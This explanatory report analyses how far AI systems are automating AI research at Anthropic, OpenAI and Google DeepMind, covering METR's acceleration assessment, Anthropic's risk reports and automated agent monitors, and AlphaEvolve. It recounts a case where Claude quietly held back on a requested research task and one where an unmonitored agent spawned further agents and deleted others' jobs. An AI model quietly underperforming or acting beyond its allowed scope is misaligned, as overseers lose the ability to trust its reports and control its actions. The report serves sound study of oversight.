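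In the second test, agents had more freedom. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another. The floor for the score was how well the weak supervisor did by itself, and the ceiling was how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. The measure was the share of the gap between them that a method closed:

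share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in about a week, and the agents recovered 97%. For example, if the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, the researchers' method would reach about 64.6% and the agents' method 79.4%.

The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, or 100 workdays, roughly ten times as much as two people working full time for a week. They used about $18,000 of computing power. At $22.50 an hour they were still cheap, and a lab can add agents much faster than it can hire researchers.

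People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, which made the project well suited to agents, since they could try many variations and keep whatever raised the score. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. This is a serious limit, because a method that works only on small models won't help a lab much in supervising its largest ones. Within the project, though, the agents designed every experiment, which is more than the speed test required of them.

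The third test measures judgement. Anthropic picked 129 moments in real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 when a researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher chose the better next step. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, did so 64% of the time.

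This sample favours the models because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The two results give a rough idea of how a model would do across a researcher's whole working day. If *p* is the share of decisions that are detours, the model would match the researcher overall when

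64*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 50, so *p* ≈ 0.68

Researchers would have to go wrong in about two-thirds of their decisions for the model's judgement to be better overall. This estimate is approximate because the 20% figure covers several models, but it makes the 64% much weaker evidence of superhuman research taste.

The second set of moments also reduces the concern that a Claude judge might favour Claude's suggestions, because a judge that simply liked Claude's style would have preferred the models there too. With 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the rise from 51% to 64% is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

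People still choose which problems to work on, and Anthropic anticipates the objection that this choice matters most. It replies that AI rarely advances through sudden insights, and that ideas like the Transformer, the network design behind current frontier models, come years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at this kind of work. If that is right, automation could speed up progress a great deal even if Claude never develops research taste.

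But the essay also reports that employees working with Claude now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. This makes choosing well more valuable, since a lab with poor judgement could use its chips to run many mediocre experiments. Anthropic expects AI to do most of the development work while people continue to set directions and judge results. It considers full RSI a further possibility.

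### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype index that combines ratings of many research tasks into a single measure. Mint reports that the company built it from internal work records, including Slack messages. Claude models do most of the rating, using the records to estimate how much of each kind of task AI does. The ratings use Epoch AI's scale from AL0 to AL5. Anthropic then calculates what share of its AI R&D falls at each level.

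In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means the work was at AL4, where a person only supervises. Raj writes in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. About 64% was therefore at AL3, where people still direct the work closely. None of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

An increase from under 1% to 26% in six months is large, but counting only the work above a cut-off can make gradual change look sudden. Many tasks may have been just below the cut-off in February. Suppose that 90 out of 100 tasks were at AL3 then and 10 were at AL2, for an average level of 2.9. If 26 of the AL3 tasks then moved up to AL4, the average would rise only to 3.16. The cut-off still matters, because a researcher who only supervises, rather than directing every step, can run several projects at once.

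Self-rating is a bigger problem. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. Claude might overrate its own work. If it did so equally every month, the trend would still hold, but the records may also have changed. Agents write long updates about what they have done, while a researcher who drops a bad idea over lunch leaves no record. As agents do more of the work, their updates could make up a growing share of the evidence. Having people rate a random sample of tasks, without seeing Claude's ratings, would help to catch overrating, but finding work missing from the records would require interviews or observation.

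Anthropic also reported that in August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. That adds up to 90,000 eight-hour workdays every 24 hours. Like OpenAI's figures for agent time, this measures activity rather than results.

No company could have people watch that many agents, so an automated monitor checks the agents' actions before they take effect. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. A second system reviews transcripts afterwards and flags around 100,000 a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies that it reviews roughly 50 to 100 million a week. About 50 of those reach a human reviewer.

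Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes cases in which the company was slow to notice what its agents were doing. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses an experiment in which Anthropic asked Claude to find new kinds of training data that cause misalignment. Claude was willing to improve existing methods but held back from inventing new ones, and staff discovered this only three days later, while reading a notebook. In another case, an employee whose AI use wasn't monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which also ran unmonitored, and the mistake was discovered after the first agent accidentally deleted other people's jobs.

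The refusal is especially relevant to automated research because if a model quietly does less than a researcher asked, the researcher may conclude that an idea doesn't work when nobody has properly tested it. Claude arguably had a good reason to hesitate here, but a lab would still need to know that it had hesitated.

Along with the index, Anthropic reported that safety work received about 6% of the computing power used for AI R&D during the week of July 13 to 20, and about 12% of the computing power used for AI-driven R&D. Anthropic describes both figures as conservative estimates and notes that some safety research takes a lot of staff time but little computing power. The figures also cover only one week, so a single large training run could change them.

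These two shares put a limit on how much of the computing power was going to AI-driven work. If that work is part of the R&D total and makes up a share *s* of it, its safety component alone is 0.12*s* of the total. This can't be more than the 6% that went to safety overall:

0.12*s* ≤ 0.06, so *s* ≤ 0.5

So if the published percentages are accurate, AI-driven projects used at most about half of Anthropic's R&D computing power that week. That is compatible with Claude leading 26% of the work, but the two figures measure different things.

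### When faster research crosses a threshold

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included thresholds for automated AI research before these measurements existed. In March 2025, the company split them into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level research and a higher one for dramatically accelerating AI progress. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the lower level. But Anthropic (2026) said on its policy page that confidently ruling out that level was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

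Anthropic's newer framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has a single threshold for automated R&D and no separate one for entry-level work. Models reach the threshold if they can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also reached if there is a "dramatic acceleration", in which AI progress, plausibly because of automation, runs at twice the fastest pace it had previously sustained for at least three generations of models.

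Double the rate means two years of progress in one. The policy gives the example of a normal year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together make a ninefold "effective scaleup". A second year would multiply this by nine again, so a year at double the rate would bring

(3 × 3)² = 81

times, rather than 18. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that the threshold refers to progress in AI capabilities and not to researchers' productivity, so uplift alone doesn't trigger it.

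By the time its models reach the threshold, Anthropic plans to have completed ambitious security projects and to have "eyes on everything" in its AI development. That means logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for problems, including suspicious behaviour by staff or models. The policy also lists stronger measures that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry but won't commit to following on its own. Reaching the threshold would not by itself require the company to stop.

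The August Risk Report, which covers the period up to July 15, addresses both ways of reaching the threshold. For the first, Anthropic uses CoBench, a test in which a model has to find the root causes of internal company problems that staff have solved. According to thezvi, an unreleased model, called Model 2 in the report, scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

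Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably, so Model 2 would probably do better on a full sample of past problems. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that it could replace the staff, because somebody had already decided that each problem was worth solving, and each had an answer. Anthropic concluded that no model could yet fully substitute for its researchers.

As for acceleration, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but that it didn't believe the work was going twice as fast, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported. The company rated the risk from automated R&D as low, with less confidence than before. It describes the doubling as a possible early warning and is more worried about a runaway process that produces an effective scaleup of between a thousand and ten billion times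 within a year. With the policy's example of ninefold growth in a normal year, that would be

log(10³) / log(9) ≈ 3.1 years, up to log(10¹⁰) / log(9) ≈ 10.5 years

of ordinary progress in a single year.

Anthropic has an incentive to report a low figure here, because a speed-up just under double keeps it below its own threshold. In its securities filing the incentive is the reverse, since investors may welcome a large figure for automation. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that models had already crossed the early-warning threshold by July 15.

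Anthropic has since given higher estimates of its own. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites speed-ups from two system cards, at least 1.5 times for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times for a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller models. On November 5, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". In the post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against the policy.

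## Outside measurements of the speed-up at Anthropic and OpenAI

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, staff from the evaluator METR worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI probably caused most of the speed-up.

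METR wanted to know whether capabilities inside Anthropic were growing faster than before, how much of any speed-up was due to AI, and what might stop it. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also shared metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model.

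METR had reasons to expect a smaller change, because improvements in AI tend to get harder to find and progress has depended heavily on growing computing power. A marked acceleration would therefore probably require some other input to grow very fast. As thezvi notes, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

### Two years of progress in one

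METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark is a poor yardstick over several years, because early models score close to zero on hard tests and later models score close to 100% on easy ones. The index gets around this with item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty, both on the same scale. In the usual form of the method, a model with ability *C* should score the following on a benchmark of difficulty *D*:

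score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. One more unit of ability raises the score to 73%, a second to 88% and a third to 95%. Equal gains in ability therefore add less to the score as the model nears the top.

Anthropic's version of the index (AECI) covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Most of the benchmarks are internal, so outsiders can't recompute the index. Anthropic combines these results with Epoch AI's public data, but the two sets overlap so little that AECI scores aren't directly comparable with public ECI scores.

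To detect acceleration, Anthropic's method fits two joined straight lines to the scores over time and divides the slope of the later line by the slope of the earlier one. By METR's estimate, the line since October 2025 is 1.9 times as steep as the one before it, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. In months of earlier progress, one year now brings

1.9 × 12 ≈ 23 months

The ends of the interval would give 18 and 34 months. METR itself, quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, says the past year brought as much benchmark progress as the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

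The interval understates the uncertainty because it assumes one method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this lower figure could arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR's overall judgement of "around twice" also draws on evidence that it can't publish, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Most of the staff on the project accepted that judgement, though there was some disagreement.

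Including unreleased models makes a big difference to the result. Anthropic finished training three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October, according to The Indian Express. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and adding data from the new models raised the estimate to 1.9. With public models alone, thezvi argues, one could still believe that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and that progress then returned to its old pace. But the unreleased models kept improving at the faster pace, which a one-off jump doesn't explain. Anyone who tracks only released models will therefore notice a change of pace months late.

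METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was. If the company's normal pace was 25% higher than the baseline, the acceleration would be about 1.5 times (1.9 / 1.25). The industry as a whole was not slow in those years. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics and attributed it to reasoning models. Epoch AI dates that change on its own index to April 2024, at the start of METR's baseline, so METR's comparison largely leaves out the industry's earlier speed-up. But if Anthropic was late to benefit from reasoning models, some of its recent gains may come from catching up.

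The index also leans towards tasks with answers that are easy to check, and passing a test can be much easier than doing acceptable work. In a March 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the recent AI-written changes that passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. METR is less sure how far the acceleration extends to broad or vaguely specified work, which includes much of research. But it also warns that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and that some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months.

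### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute in each area, and it is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in computing power, the obvious alternative explanation. Frontier labs train with more computing power every year, and their models improve as a result, but that steady growth was already part of the trend before October 2025. Computing power could explain the steeper trend only if it had started growing faster.

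METR excluded faster compute growth as a cause, which leaves better research methods, more staff, better data and AI itself. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. METR judged this figure rather than calculated it, relying partly on internal evidence that Anthropic redacted. It also drew on interviews and surveys, which suggested that AI roughly doubles the pace of progress, though METR found them hard to interpret. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in the first acceleration in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

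If Anthropic now moves at twice its old pace, AI supplies about 80% of the increase, or 0.8 of the old pace. Without AI, the company would still have sped up by about 20%. At the low end of METR's range, where the company moves at 1.3 times the old pace, the same share would mean that AI adds only 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 of the old pace. So the uncertainty about the total speed-up matters at least as much as the uncertainty about AI's share.

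Staff told METR that AI speeds up the work mainly by assisting people, not by making fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, understood METR to conclude that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A doubling has therefore probably happened well before RSI in the strict sense.

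This is also evidence about how much productivity uplift it takes to double the pace of progress. If METR is right, the pace has roughly doubled while staff report being only 12 times as productive, and even that is probably an overestimate. These figures fit Redwood Research's guess of about 5 times much better than the 40 times it attributed to Anthropic.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop further progress over the next 12 months, such as limits on algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments. It found no evidence of any significant ones, and saw a considerable risk that more capable models will speed up research further. But it has little confidence in the finding, because its understanding of several possible bottlenecks changed more than once as it received more detail. thezvi reports that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, which makes this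 one of the hardest parts of the assessment for outsiders to judge.

### Why METR discounts what staff say

The 12-fold figure is double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers the informal Slack polls behind the figure very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

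METR's distrust of such answers goes back to an experiment it ran in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had contributed to for years, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Most chose Cursor Pro, an AI code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR (2025) found that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* reports that the developers had expected AI to speed them up by 24% and, after finishing the tasks, still believed it had sped them up by 20%.

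METR described the slowdown at the time as a snapshot of early-2025 tools in one setting, and newer data in its February 2026 progress report (METR, 2026) suggested that AI had begun to speed developers up. But nobody has shown that people have become better at judging their own speed.

Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) in May said that AI tools had made their work a median of 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and 3 times as fast. METR had expected speed to rise more than value, since people may use AI to quickly do tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The tools in use in March 2025 were from the same era as those that had slowed down the developers in the trial. The two groups did different work, so both results could be right, but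 the comparison is a reason to discount remembered gains. METR's own staff gave answers at the low end.

Code counts offer another route to an estimate of uplift. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled its researchers' effective output. The idea is that people would not produce so much more code unless code had become much cheaper for them, and cheaper code lets them do more research. In a simple economic model, output rises with some power of the amount of code. If the power is one-third, because code is only one ingredient of research, eight times as much code gives

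8^(1/3) = 2

times as much output. Everything depends on the assumption that the new lines are as useful and as concise as the old ones, which is doubtful when agents write most of them. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion, and the note discloses that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its broad conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

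Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish gave the same reason in his statement and added a commercial one. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up could show others how to reproduce it and worsen the risks that concern METR. This is a fair point, since a method that speeds up research at Anthropic would presumably work elsewhere. But a company about to sell shares would want to keep a valuable method secret even if it posed no danger. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered without seeing what Anthropic removed.

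METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Even with full access, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together.

METR has little financial reason to please Anthropic. Its money comes mainly from private philanthropies, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. AI companies do give it access and free tokens, which in this case it used mostly to analyse data. But METR can't do this kind of work without a company's permission, and a company that disliked the findings could refuse next time.

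### Two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on the risk from automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the coarseness and framing of its questions, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

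METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate the research before fully automating it. November's findings support that objection, since METR now thinks Anthropic's progress has about doubled while people still direct the work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for acceleration.

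METR could compare the public version of the August Risk Report with a private one. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly be above two. METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

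The public statement was defensible because 1.97 is below two. But it was much less informative than "roughly two", the wording METR would have preferred, because a reader could take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.3. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The small difference matters because two is also the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's safety framework. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom thezvi quotes, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

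### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by Jakub Pachocki, disclosed how well the company's base models, the models that come out of pretraining, predict text they have not seen. The test text is code from OpenAI's own codebase. A model reads it in tokens, which are short chunks of text, and gives a probability *p* to each token that actually comes next. Pretraining loss, which Pachocki also calls log-perplexity, is the average of

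−ln(*p*)

over all the tokens. A model that predicted everything with certainty would have a loss of 0, though no model can get there because some of the text is inherently unpredictable. Assuming natural logarithms, as in the formula, one can turn each loss into the typical probability that the model gave to the right token.

| Model or range | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
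| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began solving major open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

The steps look small compared with the differences in what the models can do. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and that OpenAI does not know what will appear in the next range.

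METR used these data to calculate the change of pace. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, from November 2026, it found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's loss to the resources used in training, would suggest a slowdown. In a common form, loss depends on computing power *K* as

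loss = *E* + *A* / *K*^*b*

where *E* is the unpredictable part and *A* and *b* are constants. If computing power grows by the same factor every year, the reducible part of the loss shrinks by the same percentage every year. A reducible loss of 0.30 that shrinks by 10% a year falls by 0.030 in the first year and by 0.027 in the second. A curve that gets steeper therefore needs an additional cause, such as much faster growth in computing power or better training methods.

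The sevenfold figure for OpenAI is much larger than METR's estimate for Anthropic, but the two measure different things. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. OpenAI's models became far more capable in those years through post-training and reasoning, which loss does not capture. A return to progress after a long flat stretch produces a large ratio even if overall capabilities speed up only a little. On OpenAI's version of the capabilities index, the company's recent pace was only about 17% above Epoch AI's estimate for the whole frontier.

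The measurements themselves are also in doubt. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi worries that the published figures may not correct for this. For example, a passage with a total loss of 900 over 1,000 tokens has an average loss of 0.9 per token. If a new tokenizer cuts the same passage into 900 longer tokens and the model predicts it equally well, the average rises to 1.0. An uncorrected change could have hidden real progress around GPT-4o and made the later fall look more sudden. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Because OpenAI has only a small amount of held-out text, thezvi does not rule this out, but doubts it.

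Even a perfectly measured curve would not show how much AI contributed. OpenAI attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and "only in a smaller part to automation", though it says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. OpenAI's assessment is nearly the reverse of METR's 80% for Anthropic, but the two estimates cover different companies and measures, and both are judgements. Measuring loss at a fixed amount of computing power and recording who proposed each change would separate the causes better.

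Pachocki expects AI's role to grow and thinks it conceivable that many pretraining advances could come in quick succession as soon as 2027. He cites mathematics as a precedent, where OpenAI's models went from achieving little to producing groundbreaking results after one upgrade. He notes that deep learning depends more on experiments. A model can find a proof and have a computer check it within hours, but a pretraining idea that looks good on a small model may fail on a large one, and testing it at that scale takes a lot of chips.

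## Google DeepMind: AI used to improve Google's own models, chips and data centres

In May 2025, Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that searches for better algorithms. Google had already used it to schedule work in its data centres, redesign part of a chip and speed up the training of Gemini, its family of frontier models. AlphaEvolve is still the best-documented example of AI improving the tools that train AI, because Google explained how it works and gave figures for most of the gains. Google has said less about the share of its research that AI now does.

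### How AlphaEvolve works

According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who worked with AlphaEvolve, a user gives the system a problem statement in ordinary language and a first program, typically a naive solution. The user also supplies an evaluator, which runs and scores any candidate program. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process that follows to natural selection, with the score determining which programs survive.

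One of the beginner's exercises in Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve* is to find a short route through a set of towns. The first program might always drive to the nearest town it hasn't visited, and the evaluator would measure the length of the whole route. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) sets out the loop that follows. Applied to the towns, it would go like this:

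1. AlphaEvolve takes some of the better programs so far from a database and puts them into a prompt.
2. A language model changes the code, perhaps by adding a step that swaps two towns whenever this shortens the route.
3. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
4. If the program works and ranks near the top, it goes into the database, and later rounds build on it.

In the 2025 version of AlphaEvolve, Gemini Flash produced a wide range of candidates and Gemini Pro examined them in more depth, according to The Decoder's *AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's new AI system that autonomously creates better algorithms*.

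AlphaEvolve keeps a varied population of programs, because a search that kept only the single best one would tend to get stuck. A program that plans the route region by region might start out worse than the nearest-town rule and end up far better, but only if it is kept through the early rounds. AlphaEvolve can evolve several groups of programs separately, or keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

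AlphaEvolve improves a program without changing the language model it uses. The model benefits only if the program is one that Google uses to train or run models. According to The Decoder, Google could also train later models on what the search discovers.

### From a faster kernel to faster training

Several of AlphaEvolve's targets were kernels, small programs that carry out one basic operation on a chip. Google DeepMind (2025) and Google Cloud reported these gains:

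| Target | What AlphaEvolve changed | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre scheduling | The rule for assigning jobs to machines | 0.7% of Google's computing resources recovered, on average |
| Matrix multiplication in Gemini | How a kernel divides a large multiplication into smaller ones | Kernel 23% faster, Gemini's training time 1% shorter |
| FlashAttention, used in Transformer models | Low-level instructions for GPUs | Up to 32.5% faster |
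| Google's own AI chips (TPUs) | Arithmetic circuits | More efficient circuits, no figure given |

The 23% and the 1% in the second row describe the same improvement. A kernel that runs 23% faster needs 1/1.23 of its former time. If it used to take up a share *f* of the training run, then

*f* × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01, so *f* ≈ 0.053

The kernel accounted for only about 5% of training time, so by Amdahl's law even eliminating it would have saved no more than about 5%. To cut training time by 10%, Google would need speed-ups of the same size in kernels that together account for more than half of the run.

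The FlashAttention result doesn't add to Gemini's 1%, at least not directly, because it concerns code for GPUs and Google trains Gemini on TPUs.

Small percentages are still worth a lot at Google's size. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend around $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and related projects. As a rough guide to scale, 0.7% of that is about $1.4 billion. But each gain happens once. The better scheduling rule keeps recovering the same 0.7% every day, without making the next improvement easier to find. If each new discovery cut training time by 1%, it would take 69 of them to halve it (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5).

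Google DeepMind also reported that optimising a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. This is a large gain for the engineers and may matter more than the 1%, because they can move on to other problems, but it is weak evidence of acceleration.

Outsiders can't check the data-centre figures, but they have reproduced the method. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system with the same kind of loop, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. This suggests that the loop works without Google's private models, although the comparison used Google's reported scores, so the two systems may not have had equal computing budgets.

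### Why the method needs an automatic score

AlphaEvolve works by trying many programs and discarding most of them, which is practical only if a computer can judge each attempt quickly and correctly. If a search needs 10,000 attempts and each takes a minute to score, a hundred machines can score them all in 100 minutes. If scoring each attempt instead required a two-week training run on an entire cluster, the same search would take more than 380 years. Scoring ideas on small models is faster but less reliable.

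The score also has to reflect what people want. An evaluator that measured only speed would reward a kernel that quickly returned wrong answers, so Google's kernels also need correctness checks. Less obvious requirements take longer to identify, and the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the scoring that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. In Epoch AI's terms, AlphaEvolve took over much of the building and running, but the experts had more designing to do.

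Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent for research mathematics, works without such a score. One part of it proposes a solution, another looks for errors and a third revises, so a language model does the checking. In December 2025, Google's researchers tried it on 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Of the 200 answers that people could clearly evaluate, 137 were wrong and only 6.5% were useful, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*. AlphaEvolve also fails constantly, but its score filters out the failures, so nobody has to read them. Models have become far better at mathematics since then, and a computer can now score a proof by checking it if it is written in a formal language. No such checker exists for deciding which research projects should get a lab's chips.

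### What Google has built since 2025

Google Cloud now documents AlphaEvolve for outside customers, with an assistant that helps them judge whether a problem suits it. The work on homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on data without decrypting it, used the same AlphaEvolve loop to optimise code for TPUs. Both extend AlphaEvolve to new users and problems, but it still needs an evaluator.

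Dream-RSI, a framework that Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2026, aims to make scoring less expensive. Agents record what they tried and what happened, and the system builds simulators from those records. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* reports that the system can then test thousands of search strategies in simulation without repeating the expensive experiments. If this works well, it would extend AlphaEvolve's method to problems where each real trial is slow. The simulators are probably least reliable for ideas unlike anything in the records, which are often the ideas a lab most wants to test. Despite its name, Dream-RSI improves only the way agents search, which is far from RSI in the strict sense.

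General models have also taken on some of this work. Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model, on September 30, 2026. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that, in an early demonstration, a team of Argon agents analysed memory use across Google's data centres and applied optimisations that freed more than 300 tebibytes. Google estimates that the total saving will be between 500 tebibytes and one pebibyte (1,024 tebibytes). The freed memory is useful but surely a small part of what Google owns. The agents' role is more interesting, because they analysed a whole system and then changed it, whereas AlphaEvolve improved a program that an engineer had already picked out.

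### What Google disclosed about Argon's role in research

Google's main disclosures on research automation date from October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced the company's approach to the model's safety and security. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details and includes a new assessment of how far Google DeepMind has automated its own machine-learning research. The assessment found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also found that some components of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved.

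According to figures from the report cited in Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı*, AI writes more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, but only 11.9% of code changes in September 2026 had very little human involvement. The rest needed people to direct the work or contribute to it.

The second figure is much more informative than the first. It is more like the 26% of R&D that Anthropic says Claude leads, but the two aren't comparable because Anthropic's index covers many kinds of research task, while Google's figure covers only changes to code, where automation is furthest along.

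Google has described how AI is used in research itself but has given no comparable percentage. In parts of the research process, models test hypotheses, build and train experimental models and evaluate the results by themselves, according to GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026). Agents directly control a share of Gemini's computing power for these experiments, and Google DeepMind expects that share to grow. The size of that share would be one of the most useful numbers Google could publish, because computing power is scarce and giving it to agents leaves less for people's own experiments. Tamindir reports that researchers still set the goals and decide which ideas to build on.

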